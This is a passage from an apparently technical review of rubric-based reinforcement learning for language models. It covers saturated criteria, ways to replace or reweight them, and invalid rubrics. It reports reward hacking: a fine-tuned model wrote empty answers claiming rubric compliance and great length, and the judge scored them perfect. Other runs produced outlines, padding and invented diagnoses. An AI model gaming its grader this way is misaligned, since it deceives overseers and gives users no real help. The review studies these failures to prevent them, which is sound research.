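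General criteria can saturate much faster. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps for music, payments and similar purposes. One of their settings used a single list of 21 criteria for all 90 training tasks. By step 25 of 100, the model was passing about 95% of them. But if all 21 criteria apply, that still leaves roughly one failure per attempt, which is enough to distinguish between attempts in many groups, so a high average pass rate is a poor measure of how much training signal remains.

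### Full marks that nobody earned

A saturated group may also consist of bad responses that the judge wrongly passed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found this while comparing two ways to prepare a small model for rubric training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a larger teacher model saw the rubric and wrote answers, which the small model learned to reproduce. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the small model wrote its own answers, and the teacher, which again saw the rubric, supplied its probabilities for each next token. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

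At step 600, the SFT version received full credit for all eight responses in 41.2% of groups. Many of its answers had little content. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a probability distribution from statistical physics, it wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the response met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response a perfect score. The OPD version wrote out formulas for the same problem and scored 0.648.

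Wang and colleagues searched the responses for phrases that claim correctness or compliance with the rubric, and flagged 75.2% of the SFT version's responses and 1.7% of the OPD version's. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses with new instructions to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or contained a request for an answer but no answer.

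The SFT version's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the OPD version's from 0.894 to 0.889. Nearly all of the SFT version's fall came from the new instructions, which had already lowered its average to 0.422 before the check on quotations. The judge could evidently detect empty claims when instructed to look for them.

The size of the problem seems to depend on the run and the checkpoint. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to held-out science questions with similar strictness. The SFT route scored 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while the OPD route scored 0.735 and 0.829.

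Wang and colleagues did not test whether saturation causes the claims. The claims could also cause saturation, because those that fool the judge may produce many of the full-credit groups. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habit began with the teacher, which was instructed to maximise the rubric score, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened it. When they removed that instruction in a second run, the model learned to write outlines instead, telling the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. A rule for detecting outlines flagged 42.6% of its responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

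A method that retires a criterion once every response passes it will remove a requirement the policy never met if those passes are false. This risk may increase during training. Gandhi and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with those of the policy judging its own responses. In the first quarter of training, the policy passed 22.1% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 judged unmet, and in the last quarter it passed 34.9%. Regrading a saturated group under stricter instructions before changing its rubric would catch some of these false passes.

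### Dropping and reweighting criteria

The simplest remedy, deleting a criterion that every response passes, doesn't change the advantages under the standard weighted sum. Deletion subtracts the same amount from every score and changes the total weight, but standardisation cancels both changes. In the saturated fever group, the advantages would still be 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

DRACO uses a different reward, for which deletion does matter. GPT-5.4 first writes criteria from the task's instructions. It then reads each of the six attempts in the group and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds there. After merging the lists, it marks each attempt on each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable. The method then drops every criterion that no attempt failed. An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ failures among the remaining criteria gets the reward

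$$R=\frac{p-f}{p+f}.$$

Suppose one attempt has nine passes and one failure, and another has four passes and one failure. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose also that only two criteria had any failures, and that each attempt passed one of these and failed the other. After the criteria with no failures are deleted, both attempts score 0. The first had scored higher only because more of the easy criteria applied to it.

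The judge also cites the steps in the attempt that led to each verdict, and DRACO uses these citations to distribute the advantage across steps. Steps cited for passes get more of the credit when an attempt beats the group's average, and steps cited for failures get more of the blame when it falls below. Only the criteria left after deletion are counted, so deletion also focuses the update on the steps where attempts went wrong.

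AppWorld has programs that check whether the agent completed each task. Gandhi and colleagues used them for evaluation and as the reward in one comparison run. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the two test sets, the harder of which includes unfamiliar apps.

| Training reward | Normal test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Programs that check the outcome | 80.0 | 59.9 |
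| Fixed criteria | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed criteria with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| New criteria for each group | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| New criteria with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 |

Without step credit, the new criteria gained 1.0 point over the fixed list on one test and lost 1.2 on the other. These differences are about as large as the variation between neighbouring checkpoints, so the run gives little evidence that avoiding saturation helps by itself. Combining the new criteria with step credit did better, probably because specific criteria make it easier to identify the step responsible. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the deletion rule separately.

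DR Tulu, a project that trains models for long research tasks, keeps a pool of criteria and ranks them by how much their scores vary. Tian and colleagues adapted the method for video scripts. Each time a prompt comes up in training, a model reads the eight responses to it and writes one to five new criteria. The judge scores the responses on these, on the existing pool and on the original rubric, and all the scores count towards the reward. The method then removes from the pool any criterion on which all eight responses score the same, and keeps the five whose scores vary most for the next time the prompt comes up. The original criteria stay in the rubric permanently.

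In this adaptation, the trained model scored 70.4 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for a model trained with fixed rubrics. The result comes from a competing paper and a different task, so it is weak evidence about how well DR Tulu works for research. It does show that keeping the most variable criteria doesn't always train a better model than using a fixed rubric.

A gentler approach is to reweight criteria instead of deleting them. Multiplying the weights of all the unsaturated criteria by the same number has no effect after standardisation, so the weights have to change relative to one another. One option is to multiply each weight by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the share of responses that pass. Suppose that seven of eight replies to the parent include the urgent-care advice, worth 5 points, and four include the fluids reminder, worth 1. The adjusted weights are 0.55 and 0.25, so the urgent-care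 criterion counts for 2.2 times as much as the reminder instead of five times. This rule gives less weight to criteria that responses rarely fail, even though in medical advice those failures may be the dangerous ones.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats easy and hard criteria more formally. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a response of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $i$ as

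$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}},$$

where $b_i$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_i$ measures how sharply it distinguishes better responses from worse ones. A developer could estimate $\theta$ from a response's verdicts and use the estimate as the reward. The information that a verdict provides about $\theta$ is $a_i^2P_i(1-P_i)$, which approaches zero when a response is almost certain to pass.

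The model can't extract a signal from a saturated group, though, because responses with identical verdicts get identical estimates. When all the responses face the same criteria, the estimate depends only on $\sum_i a_is_i$, so the model ranks them by another weighted sum, with $a_i$ replacing importance as the weight. Estimating $a_i$ and $b_i$ also takes many responses, and a rubric written for one prompt may get only eight or sixteen responses at a time.

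### Replacing saturated criteria

Deletion and reweighting only change existing criteria, so if all of them have saturated, the group needs new ones. *RuACT* splits a saturated criterion into finer ones, while RARE replaces it and leaves the rest of the rubric unchanged.

RARE's judge first scores the eight scripts on every criterion and gives its reasons. GPT-5.4 then reads the scripts, the rubric and the reasons, and replaces up to three criteria on which all eight scripts got full credit. Each replacement has to address a difference in quality that the remaining criteria don't cover. The judge scores the same scripts again on the new criteria, so these affect the current update. RARE keeps the revised rubric for the next time the prompt is used.

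In one example, all eight scripts contained every element the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full credit because its final reveal accounted for them. Another got zero because its ghost turned out to be the character's fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Each replacement has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces. This prevents the minor criteria from dominating the total score, but it can give an unimportant criterion a heavy weight. On the fever rubric, whatever replaced the urgent-care criterion would be worth 5 of the 10 points.

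Tian and colleagues tried replacement criteria that rewarded a desirable quality, ones that penalised a flaw that had appeared in the scripts, and a mix of the two. GPT-5.4 graded the final scripts on twelve fixed measures. The scripts scored 63.7 before training and 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics. With replacement criteria, they scored 74.0 when the criteria rewarded desirable qualities, 74.6 with the mix, and 75.8 when the criteria penalised flaws.

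Gunjal and colleagues blamed guesswork for their weak pitfall criteria. RARE avoids that guesswork by showing GPT-5.4 the policy's actual mistakes. When Tian and colleagues compared both kinds of criterion on the same scripts, scores on the flaw criteria had 19.4% more variance.

GPT-5.4 wrote the replacements and also graded the results, so the gain could partly reflect that model's biases. Two other comparisons make this less likely. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the scripts from the flaw-based version better than those from fixed rubrics. Five doctoral students in computer science then compared 60 pairs without knowing which method produced each script. The majority favoured the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and fixed rubrics in 13, and the other nine were ties or split votes. On general writing the improvement was small, from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 on the WritingBench benchmark, in a single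 training run.

Replacing the criteria doesn't always make the scores differ again. In 21.8% of cases, all eight scripts still tied on the new criteria, usually with full credit. Of 846 flaw criteria that had exposed a shortcoming and reappeared unchanged in the second pass through the data, 24.5% had saturated by then.

### Training the rubric writer on tied groups

RACE also treats ties as a sign that a rubric needs to change, but it trains the rubric writer instead of asking a stronger model for replacements. Qwen3-8B both writes the rubrics and answers the prompts. While it answers prompts, RACE checks each group of responses for scores with a very small standard deviation or a large share of tied pairs. Such a group might need a better rubric, or its responses might be near-copies that no sensible rubric could separate. To tell these cases apart, RACE measures how many three-word sequences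 the responses share and how similar their meanings are.

If the responses are near-copies, RACE leaves the group out of the policy update. If they differ, it also leaves the group out, but saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later. When the share of groups with high and nearly equal scores stays above a threshold, initially 40%, the model switches to learning how to write rubrics. It writes eight rubrics for a saved prompt, and the judge uses each of them to score the saved pair. A rubric earns

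$$\text{clip}_{[-1,1]}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}\right),$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the gap between the two responses under the old rubric and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the gap under the new one. The model goes back to answering prompts when its rubrics stop improving.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, a new rubric gets the maximum reward for matching the old gap, or for reaching 0.05 if the old gap was smaller, so separating the responses further earns no extra reward. Second, the new rubric has to put the responses in the same order as the old one, which barely separated them. If the old scores were exactly equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chose that order. Chen and colleagues report that the old gap was below 0.025 in about 5% of the cases they examined.

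After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with definite correct answers, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 71.0 for training with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1. More than half of the lead over EvoLM comes from two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for factual knowledge. The baseline figures come from earlier reports. At the checkpoints Chen and colleagues measured, the share of groups in which every response received the same reward varied between 22% and 29% with no lasting rise, so the method kept the problem from growing but did not eliminate it.

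The best available evidence that partial saturation misdirects learning in practice comes from an ablation of RACE. When the policy also learned from the groups that RACE would have left out, the average score fell from 73.0 to 70.8. Filtering out only exact ties gave 70.9. Exact ties produce zero advantages, so filtering them should make little difference. The harm probably came from near-ties, where standardisation magnifies tiny differences in the scores.

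### Can the policy lose what it has learned?

Dropping a criterion removes the penalty for failing it later. Suppose every recent reply to the parent has included the urgent-care advice, so a developer drops that criterion and keeps the other three. In a later group, reply A meets all four original criteria, B leaves out the fluids reminder, C uses a medical term, and D meets the three remaining criteria but omits the urgent-care advice.

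| Reply | Score with urgent care kept | Advantage | Score with urgent care retired | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contains everything | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: no fluids reminder | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| C: unexplained term | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| D: no urgent-care advice | 0.5 | −1.69 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Once the criterion is retired, training reinforces D as strongly as A and discourages two safer replies. Dropping the advice would not directly increase the reward, but the policy might still drop it to save space or by chance, and the reward would not correct the omission.

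Tian and colleagues looked for this kind of loss in RARE, using 940 cases whose saturated criteria they had replaced during the first pass through the data. For each case, the policy wrote eight new scripts at the end of that pass and eight more at the end of training. The training judge scored every script on both the old and the new criteria.

| Measure | End of first pass | End of training |
|---|---|---|
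| Average score on old criteria | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Scripts with full credit on old criteria | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Average score on new criteria | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| Groups that differ on new criteria | 52.6% | 43.0% |

Every script had full credit on the old criteria when they were replaced. Some of the drop to 86.6% is expected even if the policy hasn't changed, because the method selects criteria that eight scripts in a row happened to meet, and a new sample will usually do slightly worse. The later rise to 90.4% suggests that the policy was not gradually forgetting. But the test didn't include a policy that kept the old criteria for comparison, so it can't rule out a small loss.

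Script writing may also be a favourable case for replacing criteria, because the new criterion can partly preserve the original requirement. For example, a script still needs a ghost to meet a criterion about whether the plot explains the ghost. But replacing a criterion about urgent-care advice with one about fluids would do nothing to preserve that advice.

DRACO provides some indirect evidence. Its policy passed 91.3% of the 21 fixed criteria without ever training on that list, compared with about 95% for the policies that did. This was partly because GPT-5.4 kept writing similar criteria, such as protecting passwords and recovering from errors, whenever they were relevant. If the policy starts to fail at something again, GPT-5.4 can restore the requirement, but only if it detects the failure in the new attempts.

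It is more reliable to keep a fixed set of base criteria and add the changing ones to it. DR Tulu always scores responses against the original rubric, and OnlineRubrics starts again from the human-written rubric at every step. A saturated base criterion has no effect on the advantages, so keeping it only adds judging time. As soon as one response fails it, the criterion counts at full weight again, as in the left half of the fever table. If the policy meets the criterion 99% of the time, this will happen in about one in 13 groups of eight responses.

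Base criteria protect only the requirements included at the start. The adapted version of DR Tulu still removes criteria added during training once they saturate, and the policy could later lose what it learned from them. The method also compares new criteria with retired ones to avoid duplicates, which could prevent the writer from reinstating a requirement that the policy has started to fail again.

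## How can a criterion that separates responses mislead training?

When the old criteria have saturated, a method that adds new ones needs a way to choose among the candidates. The simplest test is whether some current responses pass a candidate criterion and others fail it. *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on rewriting prompts and rubrics together, calls such a criterion discriminative. *EvoRubric* (2026), a paper on changing the rubric during training, bases part of the rubric generator's reward on the share of criteria that meet a similar test. These tests do not check whether the responses that pass are better than those that fail. *EvoRubric* warns that a discriminative criterion "may encode an unsupported requirement", so its method includes a separate validity check.

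### Selecting for disagreement

The standard deviation of a criterion's verdicts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. It peaks at 0.5 when half the responses pass, whether the criterion describes sound medical advice or a formatting habit.

Suppose 95% of the policy's replies to the parent of the feverish baby include urgent-care advice. Half of them also list at least eight possible causes, which the parent doesn't need. A filter keeps every criterion whose verdicts vary within a group of eight replies, so the chance that a criterion survives is

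$$P(\text{kept})=1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

The figure is 99.2% for the list of causes, which performs exactly at chance, and 34% for the urgent-care advice.

A filter like this can also increase the share of irrelevant criteria. If a rubric generator produces nine useful criteria with 95% pass rates and one irrelevant criterion with a 50% pass rate, the filter keeps about three of the useful ones on average and almost always keeps the irrelevant one. The irrelevant share of the rubric then rises from a tenth to about a quarter.

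Ranking criteria by spread favours the list criterion even more, because its verdicts vary more than those of the urgent-care criterion in 96% of groups of eight. Larger groups help only when the simple filter is used. With 64 replies, the filter would keep the urgent-care criterion 96% of the time, but a ranking would put the list criterion first almost every time.

Failure rates vary just as widely in practice. Gandhi and colleagues measured them on 720 attempts by an untrained agent, using the fixed list of 21 criteria in DRACO. The agent failed "Protects secret values" 81.8% of the time and "Uses allowed tools only" 2.8% of the time. If attempts fail independently, a filter that drops any criterion with no failures would keep the secrets rule in nearly every group of six attempts, but the tools rule in only about 16% of groups. The filter would therefore select rules by how often the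 agent breaks them, which is a poor guide to how much they matter.

Judge errors can also create spread. If all eight replies meet a vaguely worded criterion but the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each one, the verdicts vary in 57% of groups. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on expert-written rubrics, warns that ambiguous wording can make the judge's verdicts noisy. The policy can't learn from random errors because they don't depend on the reply, so they mainly add noise to the advantages. A consistent feature such as the long list is more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce it.

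*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) sets the stricter standard that each criterion should help distinguish preferred responses from non-preferred ones. It recommends removing criteria with a negative edge, meaning they tend to favour the worse response. Identifying these criteria requires outside evidence about which response is better, as does the signed difference between verdicts.

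### From a criterion to a habit

Once the list of causes earns points, training makes it more common. The formula for the best possible policy in *Chasing the Tail* gives an idea of how much. Let $v$ be the criterion's fraction of the rubric's weight and $\beta$ the penalty constant, and assume that the feature is independent of the rest of the score. The share of responses with the feature then rises from $p$ to

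$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{v/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{v/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, a criterion that rewards lists raises the share of replies with a list from 50% to 73% if it has a tenth of the weight, and to 95% if it has three tenths. A criterion for urgent-care advice with a tenth of the weight would raise the share of replies with that advice only from 95% to 98%. For small weights, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the variance of the verdicts, where $p$ is the share of replies that meet the criterion. A filter that selects criteria for spread therefore also selects the ones that will change the policy fastest.

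According to the over-discrimination argument, the criterion saturates once every reply includes the list, and the method drops it. The rubric generator then looks for another difference, which may be just as irrelevant. Because no criterion penalizes the list, the policy may keep including it and pick up a new habit as well.

Researchers have observed parts of this cycle. Policies learn features that earn points without improving the answer, such as the self-praise that *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* mentions, and the runs in *Rubric Dropout* also indicate that policies exploit fixed rubrics. New criteria also saturate. In RARE, about a quarter of the recurring flaw criteria had saturated by the second pass through the data. Methods such as RARE are designed to search for replacements. But those flaw criteria described real shortcomings, and none of these studies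 follows an irrelevant criterion through the whole cycle, so the claim that irrelevant habits accumulate has been argued but not shown.

Some evidence suggests that training makes a rubric generator's criteria less specific to the prompt. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares a generator's rubrics before and after reinforcement learning. The number of criteria hardly changed, but the generator added criteria about general qualities and dropped constraints specific to the prompt. After training, the "hard rules" in its rubrics matched 0.48 fewer expert criteria per prompt on instruction-following prompts, which have about six each, and 0.21 fewer on chat prompts. Generic criteria may be valid, but they leave more room for a policy to earn points without doing the particular task.

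*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of the request "improve my Spanish". A rubric that reads this literally would reward beginner vocabulary lists, and training would teach the policy to respond to the wording of a request instead of its context. This is an argument, not an experimental result. To avoid the problem, the rubric writers first read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why.

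### When a criterion changes meaning

A criterion can also start out measuring quality and later stop doing so. Shan and Shao call it "semantic drift" when a criterion's meaning shifts during training while its text stays the same. They suggest three causes. The policy's responses may change, so that "factual accuracy" no longer distinguishes the same things once most answers are correct as it did when most were wrong. The policy may learn to satisfy a criterion's wording without serving its purpose. Some systems also train the judge, whose standards may then shift.

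For example, the criterion "says plainly when the baby needs urgent care" might at first identify the more careful replies. If the policy then learns to add a stock sentence about emergencies to every reply, the criterion will no longer separate careful replies from careless ones, even though the judge still applies it correctly.

Shan and Shao propose measuring drift by scoring a fixed set of reference responses at different points in training:

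$$\text{Drift}(c_k,t)=1-\text{corr}(s_t,s_0),$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the scores on criterion $c_k$ at the start and at step $t$. They note that nobody has yet validated the measure. It also has a more basic limitation. If the judge stays the same and scores consistently, it gives the same responses the same scores, so the measured drift is zero however well the policy has learned to game the criterion. The measure can detect changes in the judge, but detecting the other two causes would require fresh responses from the policy and an independent assessment of their quality.

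The evidence for semantic drift is also indirect. Shan and Shao describe it as a synthesis of earlier work, unlike over-optimization, which they treat as an established finding. Their "direct evidence" comes from EvoLM, whose criteria changed from phrases like "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to specific answers. But the wording of those criteria changed too, so the example doesn't fit their own definition of semantic drift.

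### Choosing criteria by how responses behave

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when criteria are chosen for their effect on sample responses. It used 750 prompts from RubricBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with two responses and a human preference between them.

In the "direct" condition, a model wrote criteria without special constraints. In the "semantic" condition, the instructions encouraged criteria that were valid, discriminative and stable across judges. In the "calibration" condition, a program chose among revisions of the criteria based on how they scored six sample responses. The last condition used the same program, but only after a model had discarded revisions that failed a validity check.

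The sample responses came from three models and included two strong, two medium and two weak answers to each prompt. Two judges scored every response on every criterion from 1 to 5, and the program chose the set of criteria $C$ with the highest

$$U(C)=D-V-0.10R-0.02\max(0,|C|-1).$$

In this formula, $D$ is the average variance across responses, $V$ is the disagreement between judges, and $R$ is the share of criterion pairs with nearly identical scoring patterns. The last term penalises longer rubrics. The researchers knew which responses were meant to be strong, but the formula doesn't use that information. Reversing every score on a criterion would not change its variance or the disagreement between judges.

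The table shows the results on the two original responses, which the program had not used. Separation is the variance between their scores, and accuracy is the average share of pairs on which two judges agreed with the human preference.

| Condition | Separation | Judge disagreement | Invalid choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5105 | 0.2749 | – | 48.07% |
| Semantic | 0.5207 | 0.2726 | 0% | 48.44% |
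| Calibration | 0.5450 | 0.2510 | 17.84% | 49.00% |
| Semantic and calibration | 0.5295 | 0.2626 | 0% | 49.93% |

Choosing revisions by response behaviour alone separated responses the most and produced the least disagreement between judges, but 17.84% of the revisions it chose were invalid. This is the clearest measurement of the selection effect, although "invalid" covers more than irrelevance. The check compares each revision with the original criteria, and a revision can fail because it drops a requirement of the prompt, combines separate requirements, is harder to score or duplicates another criterion.

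The fall to 0% follows from the design, since the filter removes everything that fails the check. Calibration alone raised separation by 0.0345 over the direct condition, but by only 0.0190 once the filter was added. The filter also cut the reduction in judge disagreement by about half. It kept only slightly more than half of the gains, although Qian and colleagues say it kept most of them.

Accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points, or about seven more correct judgements across the 750 pairs. This is weak evidence that the filter improves judgements, especially because all four conditions scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

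Qian and colleagues found that removing the semantic check made a larger difference in their full method, ARTS-Hybrid, which breaks broad criteria into narrower ones and applies the check before calibration at each step. Without the check, accuracy fell from 64.34% to 50.39% on the chat portion of RM-Bench and from 85.59% to 77.04% on a test of whether responses stay on topic. Scores on two other benchmarks fell by 1.5 and 2.6 points.

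### Rubrics that mislead the judge

A bad rubric can also make a judge choose the wrong answer when it would have chosen correctly without a rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained judges from two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3 and Qwen3, to choose between pairs of answers. It tested the judges on a difficult part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

Each base model wrote five rubrics for every example. GPT-5 then rated each rubric from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the prompt's intent and distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. The comparison used 300 examples that had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and at least one rated 1 or 2.

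| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3 accuracy | Qwen3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With low-quality rubrics, the Qwen3 judge got a net 35 fewer examples right than with no rubric. The Tulu3 judge did worse than guessing, so the rubrics were steering it towards the wrong answer. This supports the conclusion in Chen and colleagues' survey that a sufficiently poor rubric is worse than none.

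The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of over-discriminative criteria, because GPT-5 could also have given low ratings to rubrics that were vague or didn't separate the responses. The judges in this experiment read a whole rubric before choosing between two answers, so a bad rubric could distort their overall reasoning. A judge that checks one criterion at a time might make fewer such errors, but an irrelevant criterion would still give points to the wrong response.

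Kawabata and Sugawara train judges to reject misleading rubrics. They sample 16 rubrics for each labelled pair and measure how each one changes the base model's log-odds of choosing the preferred answer. A rubric is helpful if the model chooses correctly with it and is more confident in that choice than it was without a rubric. It is misleading if it has the same effect for the wrong choice. They train the rubric generator to produce helpful rubrics and the judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, it decides without it.

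When the share of low-quality rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while that of a Qwen3 judge with the new training fell only from 76% to 70%. For Tulu3, accuracy fell from 53% to 39% with the ordinary judge and from 51% to 46% with the newly trained one. The training works because the preference labels show which way each rubric should shift the judge's decision.

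### Requiring an observed failure

Another safeguard is to add a criterion only when a response has failed in some way. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in one of its baselines. A model reads two of the policy's responses alongside the current rubric and lists concrete failures, such as omitting something the prompt asked for. It can add one or two criteria, but only if no existing criterion catches any of the failures or separates the two responses.

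The instructions also require each new criterion to describe a general type of failure and to be something a competent response could satisfy. The criterion can't require bullet points or a minimum length unless the prompt does. When in doubt, the model must leave the rubric unchanged.

Under this rule, a reply that lists only three causes of fever would not justify a new criterion, because the parent never asked for a list. A reply that neither asks for the baby's age nor covers different ages might justify one. But a failure counts only if it is visible from the prompt and the response, so a wrong medicine dose is excluded if spotting it requires outside knowledge. And if an existing criterion already catches one failure in a pair, no criterion can be added for any other failure in that pair.

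Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and averaged five scores from three instruction-following benchmarks. The average was 49.12 before training, 50.51 after training with the original rubrics and 51.04 after training with the rule. The rule's half-point gain over the original rubrics is small, given that they repeated the evaluations but not the training. They also didn't compare the rule with a version that adds any criterion that separates the responses, so the gain can't be attributed to the focus on failures.

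The main method, which changes the prompt as well as the rubric, did better, scoring 51.96. If two responses are equally strong and nearly interchangeable, a tutor model adds a new requirement to the prompt and up to two matching criteria to the rubric. Because the requirement is now in the prompt, the new criteria don't reward something outside the task. The tutor made these additions in about 28% of cases. Adding a requirement to every prompt worked less well.

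The new requirement can still be poor. In one example, the prompt asks for a friendly email telling an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note. All the responses scored 100 on the original rubric, so the tutor required the specific name of the policy. The average on the same rubric then fell to 92.5, and the standard deviation rose to 14.9. But the prompt doesn't name the policy, and the response that the researchers present as successful used the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]".

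### The cost of losing separation

Separation still matters, because criteria that never separate responses provide no signal, however valid they are. Asking a model to write discriminative criteria doesn't reliably produce them. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, such instructions raised separation only from 0.5105 to 0.5207, less than a third of the gain from testing criteria on sample responses. When they removed this testing from ARTS-Hybrid, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the chat portion of RM-Bench and by 1.4 and 0.6 points on two other benchmarks, but rose by 0.5 points on the fourth. Accuracy was lower on every benchmark when they removed the semantic check instead. This comparison measures agreement with human preferences, so it doesn't show how a policy would develop under either kind of rubric.

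*QUBRIC* gives an example in which no criterion separated the responses. A model had narrowed a prompt by referring to a specific document that wasn't in the original task. Without any facts to test, the rubric generator wrote criteria that rewarded refusing to answer. All four sampled responses tried to help, so they failed all six criteria. This lack of separation was a useful warning that something was wrong with the prompt and its rubric. After the researchers rewrote the prompt around key points from the task, 10 of 13 criteria separated the responses, but that count doesn't show whether the new criteria favoured the better responses.

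Kim and colleagues compared two ways to detect prompts that no longer separate responses. One selected prompts whose scores had a standard deviation below 3 points on a 100-point scale, and gave an average of 51.17. The other had the tutor compare two responses directly, and gave an average of 51.96. This suggests that comparing quality directly is more useful than measuring spread, but the tutor in the spread-based version also wrote the new requirements without seeing the responses, which could explain some of the gap.

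Only Qian and colleagues directly compare how well rubrics separate responses with how well the resulting policy performs. They trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 prompts using different rubrics and measured how often rewards varied within a group of eight responses. Rewards varied most often with the rubrics supplied with OpenRubrics, which Liu and colleagues had generated from preferred and rejected answers. Yet the policy trained with these rubrics scored 38.33 on HealthBench in thinking mode, compared with 38.93 for ARTS-Hybrid and 38.14 before training. Without thinking, it scored 34.85, compared with 35.18 for ARTS-Hybrid and 34.86 before training.

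Qian and colleagues conclude that differences in reward must reflect quality that matters for the task. Response lengths and the size of the policy's changes were similar across these runs, which makes them less likely explanations for the gaps. But the gaps are only 0.6 and 0.3 points, and the same 7-billion-parameter model judged both the training responses and the benchmark.

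## What if even the reference answer fails the rubric?

One way to test a criterion is to grade a reference answer on it. A good answer can fail for several reasons, which need different remedies. The task may never have asked for what the criterion requires, the criterion may conflict with another one, or the task may have no honest answer of the required kind. The criterion may also be sound, in which case both the policy and whoever wrote the reference have missed it.

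| Situation | Example for the fever prompt | How the policy can get the points |
|---|---|---|
| Not part of the task | "Lists at least eight possible causes" | Pad the reply |
| Conflicting criteria | "Uses no more than two sentences" and "gives advice for each likely case" | Write two enormous sentences |
| No honest answer | "States what is causing this baby's fever" | Invent a diagnosis |
| Sound but unreached | "Asks for the baby's age" | Ask for the baby's age |

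In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) test rubrics for spreadsheet tasks against sample solutions. They call a criterion "unfair" if the task doesn't require it or the input makes it impossible to meet, and note that a failure rate alone can't distinguish an unfair criterion from a hard one. Their judge therefore has to give evidence for every verdict, and a later step uses that evidence to determine whether the solution or the criterion is at fault.

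### Requirements outside the task

Criteria that go beyond the task may be common even in rubrics written by experts. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined HealthBench Professional, which has 525 clinical conversations and 1,135 criteria from physicians. GPT-5.4 labelled 65.4% of the criteria "misaligned or rigid", meaning they grade the wrong objective, rest on incorrect assumptions or impose needlessly narrow requirements that the prompt didn't ask for. In a majority vote of five models, the figure was 55.9%.

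The true share is probably lower. The models agreed poorly about which criteria were faulty. Their average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30 for each type of fault, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when judging whether responses met the criteria.

Models also seem to overuse the label "misaligned". Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert rubrics in eight known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each version. The model found every misaligned rubric, but only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned actually were. It recognised just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, though some of these may have had real faults that nobody had noticed.

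A policy can meet an unnecessary criterion truthfully. If a criterion asks for eight causes of fever and the reply lists eight real ones, the judge is correct to give credit. This is still reward hacking, because the parent gets no better advice.

### Conflicting criteria

Two criteria can each be reasonable and still conflict. A worried parent needs a very short reply and also advice for each likely case, but hardly any good reply can provide both. The policy can technically satisfy both criteria by writing two sentences of 200 words each. If the judge doesn't accept that, training favours whichever criterion has the higher weight, even if the other matters more to the parent.

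Two criteria may conflict if some responses meet each one but none meets both. A single group of responses gives only weak evidence of this. Even if the criteria are independent and half of all responses meet each one, about 10% of groups of eight will contain no response that meets both.

### When all credit is false

If no honest answer can meet a criterion, only a reply that invents something or one that the judge misreads can earn credit for it. In both cases, the credit doesn't reflect the quality the developers wanted to measure.

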